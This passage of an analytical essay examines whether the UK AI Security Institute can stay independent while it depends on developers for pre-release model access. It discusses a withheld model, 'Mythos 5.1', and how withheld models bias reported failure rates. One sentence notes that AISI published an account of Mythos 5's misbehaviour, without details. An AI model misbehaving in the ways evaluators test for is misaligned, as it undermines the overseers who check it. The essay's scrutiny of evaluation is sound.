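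These choices seem to reflect convenience more than distrust of CAISI. Booz Allen's finding about insecure code was closer to Cotton's argument than anything in the DeepSeek evaluation. The chairmen's source probably came up first in a search. Amazon's chief executive could speak directly to the Treasury Secretary, while CAISI's head seems to have had no such access.

British legislators who want tougher AI rules often cite industry insiders. More than 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign for binding regulation in December 2025, and Lord Goldsmith, one of its leaders, argued that senior figures in AI were "blowing the whistle" while governments lagged far behind. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* also reports a prediction by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, that humanity may have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves. AISI does not recommend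 policy, so campaigners who want to quote a policy demand have to use other sources.

### Can an institute that needs permission be independent?

AISI depends on AI companies for access to the models it is supposed to check, and it belongs to a government that wants those companies' investment. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, still calls it one of the few "independent bodies" with direct access to the most powerful models before release. In February 2025, DSIT's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the institute's new name and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth. By March 2026 ministers had signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When an MP asked whether these contained specific, measurable deliverables, Narayan pointed to the published texts.

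AISI's dependence on companies for access to models became visible on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Similar American organisations did get access.

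AISI published its account of Mythos 5's misbehaviour four weeks before the release, but there is little evidence that it was denied the model in retaliation. By AISI's own account, no organisation outside the United States had the model. The objection holds even without retaliation, because an institute that can lose its access for any reason has a motive to soften its criticism.

Withheld models would bias AISI's overall failure rates as well as its trend lines, even if its staff reported every result accurately. For example, if developers produced ten models, four of them with a serious weakness, and withheld two of those four, AISI would test eight models and report that 25% have the weakness, when the real share is 40%. More careful testing of the eight would not correct the figure.

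So far AISI's publications show little sign of politeness towards companies. It published damaging findings on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models between August and October, and the Cabinet Office still described the relationship with Anthropic as close collaboration. The objection applies more to claims about the whole industry, such as the trend lines, than to a finding that a specific model failed.

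Dependence on developers for access also affects other evaluators unevenly. Academics don't need permission, but they can usually test only what the public can use. Developers can test all of their own models and choose what to disclose. Open-weight models remove this problem for all of them, which is one reason Cisco, its academic partners and CAISI could each reach a result on DeepSeek that the others could check. In that case CAISI did not depend on the developer, but it did depend on an administration that had already told it which country's models to examine.
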